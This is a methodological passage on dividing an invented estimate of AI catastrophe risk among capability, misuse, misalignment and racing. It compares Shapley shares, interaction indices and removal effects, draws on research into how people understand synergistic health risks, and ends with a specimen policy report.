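### Zero, two or three points

The race–misalignment term in the running example is 3 points with the SII, 2 with the STI at order 2 and 0 with any of the efficient indices at order 3. Someone campaigning for limits on racing could quote the 3 and an opponent could quote the 0, and both would have calculated correctly from the same table. Critics of interaction indices can fairly say that this gives authors too much freedom.

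Shares depend on the same kind of choice, though, since racing gets 2.67 points only if authors agree to divide every dividend equally. The 0 at order 3 also comes with a separate term of 6 for capability, misalignment and racing together, so it misleads only people who see it without the other terms.

Authors can deal with much of the remaining problem by stating their choices, preferably before they see the estimates. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) make this argument for methods that give each input of a machine learning model a single score. They claim that every such method makes assumptions, and that a result that depends on the baseline is a failure only if the researchers leave the baseline unstated or claim that their answer is the only correct one.

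They propose a checklist of ten items for such studies. It covers single scores rather than interactions, but most of it adapts easily:

| Item in the checklist | Equivalent for AI risk |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Whose estimates these are, of which outcome, by what date and on which scale |
| Features and display | What each cause means, and how the authors rounded or rescaled the numbers |
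| Baseline | The reference world |
| Meaning of absence | Whether the other causes stay fixed when one is absent |
| Combinations sampled | Which scenarios the experts estimated and which a model filled in |
| Axioms | The index, its order and whether its terms add up to the total |
| Approximation and uncertainty | The number of experts and the standard error of every term |
| Sanity checks | Whether the interactions shrink towards zero after shuffling each expert's answers among the scenarios |
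| Faithfulness and stability | How well the terms reproduce the table, and how much they change when the experts answer again |
| Known failure modes | For example, a pair term that averages positive and negative effects |

The item on uncertainty matters most for joint terms, which are less precise than shares. With independent errors of 3 points in the estimates, the SII for racing and misalignment is 3, with a 95 percent interval from about −3 to 9. Printing "3.00" would hide the fact that the forecasters can't be sure of the sign. Some authors may prefer to leave out such a weak estimate, but many readers would then probably assume that the causes add, rather than treat the interaction as unknown.

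Sarpong and Commey offer their checklist as a proposal, not an established standard. Its ten declarations disclose how a calculation was done, which would help another researcher reproduce it. They won't help a minister who reads two pages of a report and never reaches the appendix. Sarpong and Commey list as open questions which axioms people want an explanation to satisfy and whether satisfying them makes explanations more useful.

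### How people judge combined hazards

Most of the evidence on comprehension comes from health research, where "synergistic" means, as it does on the additive scale, that the combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate effects. In *Lay Understanding of Synergistic Risk*, Hampson, Andrews and colleagues (1998) interviewed 50 people about radon and smoking, which are synergistic in causing lung cancer. The participants read a brochure about the risk, but their ratings afterwards showed no sign that they had noticed the synergy. Thirty-two percent knew little or nothing about radon.

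In *Measuring perceptions of synergistic circulatory disease risk due to smoking and the contraceptive pill*, French, Gayton and colleagues (2002) gave 241 students four descriptions of a woman's risk factors. Smoking and pill use were each either high or low, so the descriptions formed a scenario table for two causes. Each student estimated the risk of circulatory disease using one of three rating methods. The answers fitted an additive model under all three methods. This may not have been a mistake, because the medical evidence for a synergy is mixed.

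Earlier studies generally found that people judged the combined risk to be less than the sum of the separate risks. Some of those results may come from the way researchers asked. On a seven-point scale, a person who gives one hazard a 5 and another a 4 can't give the combination more than 7, however dangerous it seems. Dawson, Johnson and Luke (2014) say in *Using risk model judgements to better understand perceptions of synergistic risks* that research on the subject has relied on measures of questionable validity, and they recommend asking people directly to compare the combined risk with the separate ones.

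The same three researchers had already tested whether people believe synergy is possible. In the two experiments in *Do People Believe Combined Hazards Can Present Synergistic Risks?* (2012), participants read scenarios with additive or synergistic risks and judged whether each could happen. The proportion who believed a synergy was possible fell linearly as its size increased. Participants also thought certain combinations were more likely to be additive or weakly synergistic than strongly synergistic, despite scientific evidence to the contrary. The results did not depend in any simple way on whether the hazards concerned health or social problems.

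This is a problem for the running example, where nearly all of the risk is synergy. In another study, however, Dawson and colleagues found that participants who did recognise synergy often pointed to a mechanism, such as a chemical reaction between two drugs. Others simply added one hazard to the other, which omits any synergy.

### Messages that helped

Dawson, Johnson and Luke (2013) used that finding to design a test of different messages, published in *Risk Analysis* as *Helping Individuals to Understand Synergistic Risks*. They gave 127 postgraduate students booklets about cancer of the oesophagus, the tube that carries food to the stomach. About 2 in 100 heavy smokers develop this cancer, as do 6 in 100 heavy drinkers and 29 in 100 people who both smoke and drink heavily.

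Every booklet explained that alcohol and tobacco each raise the risk. One group received nothing more. Another also read about the mechanism, in which alcohol acts like a glue that makes the toxins in smoke stick to the lining of the oesophagus. A third group saw three grids of 100 squares, with 2, 6 and 29 squares coloured black. The last group received both the explanation of the mechanism and the grids.

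The students then put the booklets aside. The questionnaire gave everyone the figures of 2 and 6 in 100 and asked whether the risk for someone who does both is less than, equal to or more than their sum. It also asked for an estimate of that risk, and the researchers counted answers between 27 and 31 in 100 as accurate.

| Extra information | Students | Judged the risk to be more than the sum | Gave an accurate estimate |
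|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 43% | 0% |
| Mechanism | 32 | 53% | 7% |
| Probabilities | 28 | 68% | 59% |
| Both | 37 | 78% | 51% |

Only the group given both kinds of information recognised the synergy significantly more often than the group given neither. This doesn't show that the mechanism adds anything to the probabilities, because the difference between 68 and 78 percent is about the size of its standard error. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to detect such a difference reliably. Even with the best booklet, about a fifth of the students failed to recognise the synergy minutes after seeing grids in which 29 is more than 2 plus 6.

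Skill with numbers made no significant difference, although most of these students were good with numbers. The mechanism alone also seemed to make students more willing to quit smoking if they were heavy smokers and drinkers, with an average rating of 4.53 out of 7, compared with 3.30 in the group with no extra information. The group that saw only the probabilities averaged 4.54, so the mechanism had no clear advantage over the probabilities.

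The successful booklets gave the risk of each hazard alone and of both together, and left readers to see the difference. None of the booklets contained an interaction term. The experiment therefore supports publishing a few entries from the scenario table more than publishing an index. In the running example, a similar message might read, "Capable misaligned systems add 3 points of risk without a race and 9 with one, because hurried developers miss problems that careful testing would catch."

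The format of the numbers probably matters too. Dawson and colleagues report that pie charts in the radon brochure, and bar graphs in a later study by other researchers, failed to convey synergy. In one-to-one training, people learned to judge the joint risk of smoking and drinking fairly accurately by making repeated estimates and receiving feedback, but the training took at least an hour per person.

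According to the slides of *Subtractive Risk Judgments in Health and Medical Care Decisions*, consumers tend to judge a high risk and a low risk together as less serious than the high risk alone, apparently because they average the two. Stacked bars helped correct this. In the running example, a stacked bar would suit the dividends or the STI, because their terms are never negative and sum to 16. It would not suit the SII, whose pair terms sum to 19, or Faith-Shap, which has negative terms.

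### Readers of machine learning explanations

Machine learning researchers have developed most of the recent interaction indices but have rarely tested whether people understand them. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) called for studies of this and warned that interactions among several features are often hard to visualise and understand.

The few results are discouraging. In the user study of *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to ordinary users, only a few participants could correctly read a coloured grid of how two features jointly affect a prediction. Experts also had trouble. *FINCH* (2025) tested a visual tool on five people experienced in machine learning. One of its views draws a feature's main effect as a separate line, so the remaining gap is the interaction. All five struggled with this view, though three eventually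 felt they understood it. They liked the tool overall and quickly grasped its basic method of showing predictions for a chosen subset of cases. That method is closer to reading entries from a scenario table than to reading an interaction term.

Single shares are not easy to read either. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations in the context of the European Union's data protection law. Some of these explanations came from SHAP, a popular tool that calculates Shapley values for a model's inputs. One participant said they made the model understandable, another found a plot "too difficult for me", and two thought the explanations might mislead people. Leaving out interactions makes a report shorter but doesn't guarantee that readers will understand the shares.

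Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, say that single Shapley values can mislead and that a full list of combinations is too hard to interpret. As a compromise, they sort features into groups whose members interact and report one number per group. This works best when the groups interact little with one another. The running example does not meet that condition, because every joint dividend includes capability. If capability, misalignment and racing formed one group and misuse the other, the groups would add 9 points and 1 point on their own, and 6 of the 16 points would be missing.

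Faith-Shap reproduces the scenario table more closely than the STI, but that is no evidence that people will understand it better. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined 3,735 cases of people working with an AI system and its Shapley explanations, and found that the usual quantitative measures of a good explanation did not match how well people made decisions. Relying on those measures could even favour explanations that encourage people to accept the system's answer without improving their decisions.

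### From cancer booklets to policymakers

Nobody seems to have tested any of these formats on policymakers reading estimates of AI risk. Policymakers probably share the habit of adding, since it appears with different hazards and in both health and social examples. A list of shares would reinforce the habit, because the shares add up to the total.

The mistake would be different, however. Students in the cancer study knew the risk of each habit alone, and those who added the two figures expected 8 cancers in 100 instead of 29. Readers of shares know the total but have to guess what each cause does alone. If people with neither habit had no risk, the Shapley shares of the 29 cancers would be 12.5 for smoking and 16.5 for drinking. Someone who took these as separate effects would get the total right but think that smoking alone causes 12.5 cancers in 100, when it causes 2. Readers of the shares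 in the running example would likewise overestimate what racing does by itself.

Explaining a mechanism may help readers less for AI. Alcohol acting as a glue is easy to picture, and several laboratory studies support it. The claim that a race makes developers miss misaligned systems is plausible but much harder to check. A vivid story about it could persuade readers of a synergy that the estimates barely support, so any such story should appear next to the interaction term's uncertainty. Dawson and colleagues also found that experience with combined hazards helps people recognise synergy, but nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe.

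Unlike the participants in these studies, policymakers can ask questions, consult advisers and return to the same subject many times. An hour of training with feedback is impractical for the general public but not for a dozen officials who will use a risk estimate for years.

A trial could use the additive world to test officials' understanding. Half of them would receive a report on the running example, and the other half would receive a report on the additive world in the same format. Each official would then say how much risk misalignment and racing add without capable AI. The correct answer is 0 for the running example and 6.17 for the additive world. If the reports contained only shares and the total, they would be identical, so they could not lead both halves to the right answer. If they included pair terms or selected scenarios, they would differ, and the trial would show whether the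 officials noticed.

Such a trial should also include people who hear only one number from the report, as many policymakers might. "Racing accounts for 17 percent of the risk" correctly describes its share in both worlds, but racing does harm on its own only in the additive world.

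## Which terms help in choosing what to do

In the running example, ending the race would halve the risk, from 16 points to 8, even though racing's share is 2.67 points, or 17 percent. An official who hears that racing accounts for 17 percent of the risk may expect ending the race to remove only that much.

### The removal effect of a cause

A cause's removal effect is the fall in risk when that cause returns to its reference level and the others stay in the full scenario. A dividend appears only while its combination is complete, so removing a cause eliminates every dividend that contains it and leaves the rest unchanged. The removal effect is therefore the sum of those dividends:

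- Capability: 4 + 3 + 6 + 2 = 15
- Misalignment: 3 + 6 = 9
- Racing: 6 + 2 = 8
- Misuse: 1 + 4 + 2 = 7

Nuclear engineers use a similar measure. In a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined the "risk reduction worth" of a safety feature as how far the risk would fall if the feature never failed. They considered it useful for setting priorities.

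The removal effects add up to 39 points, far more than the total risk:

| Cause | Risk it adds alone | Share | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0 | 6.17 | 15 |
| Misuse | 1 | 3.67 | 7 |
| Misalignment | 0 | 3.50 | 9 |
| Racing | 0 | 2.67 | 8 |
| Sum | 1 | 16 | 39 |

The column for what a cause adds alone leaves out joint risk, the shares column divides it among the causes involved, and the removal effects column counts it in full for each of them. The 6 points of CAR appear in three removal effects because removing any one of the three causes would prevent all 6. The removal effects correctly sum to 39, but no set of removals could reduce risk by that much, because the same 6 points can be prevented only once.

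Epidemiologists meet the same arithmetic. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, describe 1,000 people exposed to both asbestos and smoking, 35 of whom get lung cancer. Of those cases, 21 need both exposures, 9 need only smoking, 4 need only asbestos and 1 needs neither. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases (86 percent) and removing asbestos would prevent 25 (71 percent), which adds up to 157 percent. (Their paper prints 61 and 147 percent, apparently a slip.)

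Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) warns that if removing one risk factor would prevent 50 percent of deaths and removing another would prevent 30 percent, the remaining 20 percent are not necessarily unexplained.

### Why the ranking changes

Racing has the smallest share but the third-largest removal effect. Misuse has the second-largest share but the smallest removal effect. The rankings differ because a share includes only a third of each triple, while a removal effect includes all of it, and racing acts only in triples.

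Comparing the two causes in each background shows where they change places:

| Also present | Risk with misuse | Risk with racing |
|---|---|---|
| neither C nor A | 1 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| C and A | 8 | 9 |

Misuse has the larger share because it adds more risk than racing in three of the four backgrounds. But only the last row matters for choosing which one to remove from the full scenario. Removing racing reduces risk more, since it leaves 8 points and removing misuse leaves 9.

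The ranking of misalignment and racing doesn't reverse, because misalignment adds at least as much as racing in every background. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about choosing training data for machine learning models. If every item in a group is at least as good as every item outside it, whatever other data are present, then picking the items with the highest Shapley values gives the best group of that size.

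They also proved that, without some condition of this kind, any rule that uses only Shapley values does no better in the worst case than guessing which of two sets is better. In their example, three organisations have equal Shapley values even though two of them hold identical training data, so the values provide no reason to avoid choosing those two together.

The theorem also covers lists of single removal effects. These lists correctly give what removing one cause would save, but not what removing two would.

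### When remedies overlap

Removing misalignment lowers the risk by 9 points and removing racing lowers it by 8, but removing both lowers it by 11 rather than 17, because removing either one already eliminates the 6 points of CAR. Once misalignment is gone, removing racing lowers the risk by only 2 more points. If racing is removed first, removing misalignment then lowers it by only 3.

The overlap is 9 + 8 − 11 = 6 points. For any two causes i and j, with N standing for all the causes and N \ i for all except i, it equals

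v(N) − v(N \ i) − v(N \ j) + v(N \ ij)

This is the full-scenario interaction, the second difference for i and j when every other cause is present. So if two causes reinforce each other in the full scenario, their remedies overlap by the same amount.

| Pair | Removal effects added together | Saved by removing both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and M | 22 | 16 | 6 |
| C and A | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| C and R | 23 | 15 | 8 |
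| A and R | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| M and R | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| M and A | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The overlap is also the sum of the dividends for all combinations that include both causes. Grabisch and colleagues define such sums for combinations of every size and show that these sums and the total are enough to rebuild the scenario table. They therefore contain the same information as the dividends, but are measured from the full scenario instead of the reference world.

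Redundant causes have the opposite effect. If two independent routes to catastrophe each have a probability of 50 percent, the total risk is 75 percent. Closing one route lowers the risk by only 25 points, because the other may still lead to catastrophe. Closing both lowers it by 75. Suppose closing each route costs as much as a 30-point reduction in risk is worth. Someone who considers the routes one at a time would reject both measures, even though together they lower the risk by 75 points for a cost equivalent to 60.

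The AI system with three safeguards, where two failures are enough for a disaster, is a more extreme case. If all three have failed, repairing any two prevents the disaster, but repairing only one does not. The removal effects are all zero, which could persuade a reader that repairs are pointless, and the shares of 1/3 each could suggest that one repair would prevent a third of the disaster. *MinShap* (2026) describes the same gap between shares and removal effects in machine learning, where an input can have a positive Shapley value although it adds no information once the other inputs are known.

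Causes can interact even when their overlap is zero. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people, one who falls ill after either of two exposures and one who falls ill only after both. Each exposure alone causes one case and both cause two, so the effects add up exactly, even though the exposures are redundant for one person and synergistic for the other. Someone who wants to prevent as many cases as possible doesn't need to know the mechanism, because removing either exposure prevents one case and removing both prevents two.

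### Partial measures

Most policies weaken a cause without removing it. Owen's multilinear extension, m + 4cm + 3ca + 6car + 2cmr in the running example, also covers these if each letter stands for the remaining strength of a cause, from 0 at its reference level to 1 in the full scenario. Halving racing sets r to 0.5, so the risk falls from 16 to 12. Halving misalignment saves 4.5 points. Halving both saves 7, because the two measures overlap by 1.5 points. If x and y are the fractions by which a programme reduces misalignment and racing, it saves

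9x + 8y − 6xy

The first two coefficients are the removal effects and the third is the overlap. Reliability engineers measure a component's importance with the same kind of slope as 9 and 8. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* explains that Birnbaum's measure is the rate at which a system's reliability changes as one component's reliability changes and the others' stay constant.

Small measures hardly overlap, so overlap matters mainly for ambitious programmes. Reducing all four causes by 10 percent lowers the risk by 3.6 points, close to the 3.9 points from adding up a tenth of the effect of removing each cause.

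The interaction also affects how to divide the money. Suppose removing misalignment costs as much as ending the race, and half a removal costs half as much. The same budget then pays for removing misalignment, ending the race or halving both, which reduce the risk by 9, 8 and 7 points respectively, so it is better to concentrate on one. With the two independent routes, it is better to spread the money, because halving both probabilities reduces the risk by 31.25 points, from 75 to 43.75 percent, while closing one route reduces it by 25. In practice, the first steps against a cause are often the cheapest, which favours spreading in both cases.

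The formula also works for a policy that affects several causes. If an agreement that ended the race also reduced capability by a fifth, it would save 9.4 points instead of 8.

All of this assumes that risk changes in proportion to each cause. The assumption is exact if halving racing means halving the probability of a race, independently of the other causes. It may be badly wrong if halving racing means making the race milder. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, halving the enmity between two teams reduced the risk of disaster from 50 percent to 0, not to 25 percent. Forecasters considering a particular measure that would only partly remove a cause should directly estimate the risk under that measure.

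### A budget of 10 units

Suppose a government has 10 units to spend. Removing capability costs all 10, removing misuse or misalignment costs 6 each, and ending the race costs 4. The cost of removing capability includes the benefits of the AI systems that society would give up. The government can afford three packages that use the whole budget:

| Package | Shares added together | Removal effects added together | Points actually saved |
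|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 6.17 | 15 | 15 |
| Misuse and racing | 6.33 | 15 | 13 |
| Misalignment and racing | 6.17 | 17 | 11 |

A planner who adds up shares would choose misuse and racing, which saves 13 points. A planner who adds up removal effects would choose misalignment and racing, expecting to save 17 points but saving only 11. Only a planner who subtracts the overlaps would choose capability, which saves 15.

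Shares do better than removal effects here, partly by luck. They give racing and misalignment little credit for the triple they belong to, which makes choosing both look less attractive. But the shares of all three packages are nearly equal, and adding up shares never predicts what a package will save.

Updating after each purchase doesn't find the best package either. A planner might remove racing first, because that saves the most points per unit. Of the two measures still within budget, removing misuse would then save 5 points and removing misalignment 3, so the planner would end up removing racing and misuse. The government has to compare complete packages instead. With 2 more units, it could remove both misuse and misalignment and save all 16 points.

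Borgonovo and Smith (2011), in *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems*, analyzed a risk model that NASA developed for planning space missions and found that managers who ignored interactions could focus on the wrong components. This is evidence for taking interactions into account when a policy changes several components at once, though not for any particular Shapley index.

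### The indices as decision aids

The budget example used full-scenario interactions. The SII and the order-2 STI would have given smaller overlaps for every pair that interacts. For misalignment and racing, the overlap is 6 points with the full-scenario interaction, 3 with the SII and 2 with the STI.

Both indices average over situations the decision-maker isn't in, including the case without capable AI, where misalignment and racing don't interact. A planner who used the SII as the overlap between misalignment and racing would expect removing both to lower the risk by 14 points, and one who used the order-2 STI would expect 15, but the correct figure is 11.

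With the three safeguards, the SII is zero for every pair. Repairing one safeguard alone saves nothing, so a planner who took the zero as the overlap between two repairs would conclude that making both also saves nothing. In fact, two repairs prevent the disaster.

A table of removal effects for single causes and pairs avoids these errors. It also requires only 11 of the 16 risk estimates: the full scenario, the four scenarios with one cause removed and the six with two removed. Forecasters can skip the reference world, which they often know least about. The table doesn't cover the removal of three or more causes. A planner who used it to predict the risk with all four causes removed would get 16 − 39 + 31 = 8 points instead of 0, because the table omits the overlaps among three causes. If a policy might remove three causes, forecasters should estimate that scenario too.

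*Feature Importance* (2023) raises a related objection to using Shapley values in statistics. It finds no clear reason why a variable's importance should depend on every possible smaller model, or why importance should add up when variables interact. It also asks, "What does a Shapley value of 7.2 mean?" A removal effect of 8 plainly means that ending the race would save 8 points if nothing else changed.

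The best reason to prefer an average is that other things usually do change. If researchers solve misalignment before an agreement on racing takes effect, the agreement will save 2 points instead of 8. If capability stays at its reference level, the agreement will save nothing. A share takes account of all these backgrounds, whereas a removal effect depends entirely on one.

Shares can also be defined through removals. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes a method by Eide and Gefeller that removes exposures one after another and records what each removal adds. Averaging the results over every possible order gives the Shapley value. Racing's share of 2.67 is therefore the average amount that ending the race would save if a programme removed all four causes in random order.

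Some experiments support averaging. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which Shapley values selected better training data than leave-one-out values, which measure the effect of removing one item from the full dataset. But it also cites cases in which the items with the highest Shapley values did worse than a random selection. Several items with the same strengths can all have high values, even though a model needs only one of them.

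The proposed remedy accounts for overlap between items by calculating Shapley values separately for each example that the model should get right, then combining them so that a second item with the same strengths counts for less.

Forecasters who are uncertain about the future also don't need the SII's weights, since they can use their own probabilities. For misalignment and racing, the SII's value of 3 is the expected interaction for someone who thinks capability has a 50 percent chance of being present. At 90 percent, the expected interaction is 5.4.

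Indices have smaller statistical errors than removal effects and overlaps. If every scenario estimate has an independent error of 3 points, a removal effect has a standard error of 4.2 points and an overlap one of 6, compared with 1.7 for a share and 3.2 for an SII pair term. With errors that large, the government in the budget example could not be confident that removing capability saves more than removing misuse and racing. Switching to shares would not solve this, because even a precise share does not measure what a removal saves. It would be better to ask more experts about the few scenarios that the decision depends on.

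Sometimes nobody can say how much an intervention would affect any of the causes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* discusses a comparable case, in which regulators sort a plant's components by importance and then decide which ones need special treatment, without calculating how much the treatment reduces the risk. A rough ranking is enough for this, but the importance measures they mostly use start from the plant as it is, much as removal effects start from the full scenario.

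### When shares are the right tool

Some tasks require one figure per cause, and the figures must add up to the total. Suppose a law creates a 16-unit compensation fund and pays for it with a levy on activities linked to each cause. Setting the levy by the removal effects would collect 39 units, and setting it by what each cause does alone would collect only 1. Setting it by the shares would collect exactly the 16 units needed.

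One could also scale the removal effects down so that they sum to 16, which would give misuse 2.87 units. But the result depends on how the government organises the fund. Scaling the effects separately in two funds, one for risks that involve misuse and one for risks that involve misalignment, would give misuse 3.27 units. Its Shapley share is 3.67 either way, because of the linearity axiom. Scaling also fails for the three safeguards because their removal effects are all zero.

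This makes shares a reasonable way to divide a bill, but it doesn't settle who deserves to pay. Under the symmetry axiom, a terrorist and a careless developer get equal shares if they contribute the same amount to every combination. A law would probably also account for intent, negligence and ability to pay.

Shares have a similar advantage in engineering. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) uses shares called Shapley effects to study which uncertain inputs influence whether a system fails. When two inputs are correlated, some older measures count the part they have in common twice and others leave it out. The paper's Shapley effects divide it between the inputs, are never negative and add up to 100 percent, so analysts can rank the inputs. But these effects measure how much each input contributes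 to the uncertainty about failure, not how many failures an intervention would prevent.

When a risk is purely joint, a cause's Shapley value can be much smaller than the reduction in risk from removing that cause. If a 16-point risk arises only when all four causes are present, each cause has a Shapley value of 4 points, but removing any one of them would eliminate all 16. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a model multiplies independent inputs centred at zero and every input gets the same Shapley value, whatever its own value is.

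Shares on the log scale can give the right ranking for such products. In the models of Murray and colleagues, returning a factor to its baseline divides the losses by the same amount that AI had multiplied that factor, so the factor with the largest log share is the best one to return to its baseline. But defenders may be able to block a step completely. Because every step of an attack is necessary in these models, that would stop the attack even if AI gives attackers no help with that step. Defenders who concentrate on the steps where AI helps most could therefore miss one that is easier to block.

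### A specimen report

A one-page report on the running example could give the risk that remains after each measure and mention the shares only for readers who need to divide the total. The version below assumes a reference risk of 1 percent and independent errors of 3 points. Its figures, like those in the example, are invented.

#### What would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100?

Our forecasters put the risk at 17 percent if AI is highly capable, some people try to use it for mass harm, some systems have the wrong goals, and developers are racing. We call these four causes capability, misuse, misalignment and racing. The table shows the risk if one or two of them return to their reference levels and the others stay the same. The reference levels are the AI systems of 2020, no attempts at mass harm, systems with only the intended goals, and developers who all complete agreed safety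 tests before each release.

| Causes removed | Risk that remains | Points saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 0 |
| Capability | 2% | 15 |
| Misalignment | 8% | 9 |
| Racing | 9% | 8 |
| Misuse | 10% | 7 |
| Misuse and misalignment | 1% | 16 |
| Misuse and racing | 4% | 13 |
| Misalignment and racing | 6% | 11 |
| Capability and misuse | 1% | 16 |
| Capability and misalignment | 2% | 15 |
| Capability and racing | 2% | 15 |

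Adding the savings from separate rows can count the same reduction twice. Removing both misalignment and racing saves 11 points, not 17, because 6 points of the risk require both causes. Removing either cause eliminates those 6 points, so both rows include them.

Each reduction in risk could easily be 8 points higher or lower, so the ranking of misalignment, racing and misuse is uncertain. The table leaves out the costs of each measure and the benefits of capable AI.

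Of the 16 points above the reference risk, 1 comes from misuse alone and 15 come from combinations of capability with other causes. To divide the 16 points among the causes, for example to set a levy, you can use the Shapley shares, which are 6.17 for capability, 3.67 for misuse, 3.50 for misalignment and 2.67 for racing. These shares do not measure how much removing a cause would reduce the risk.
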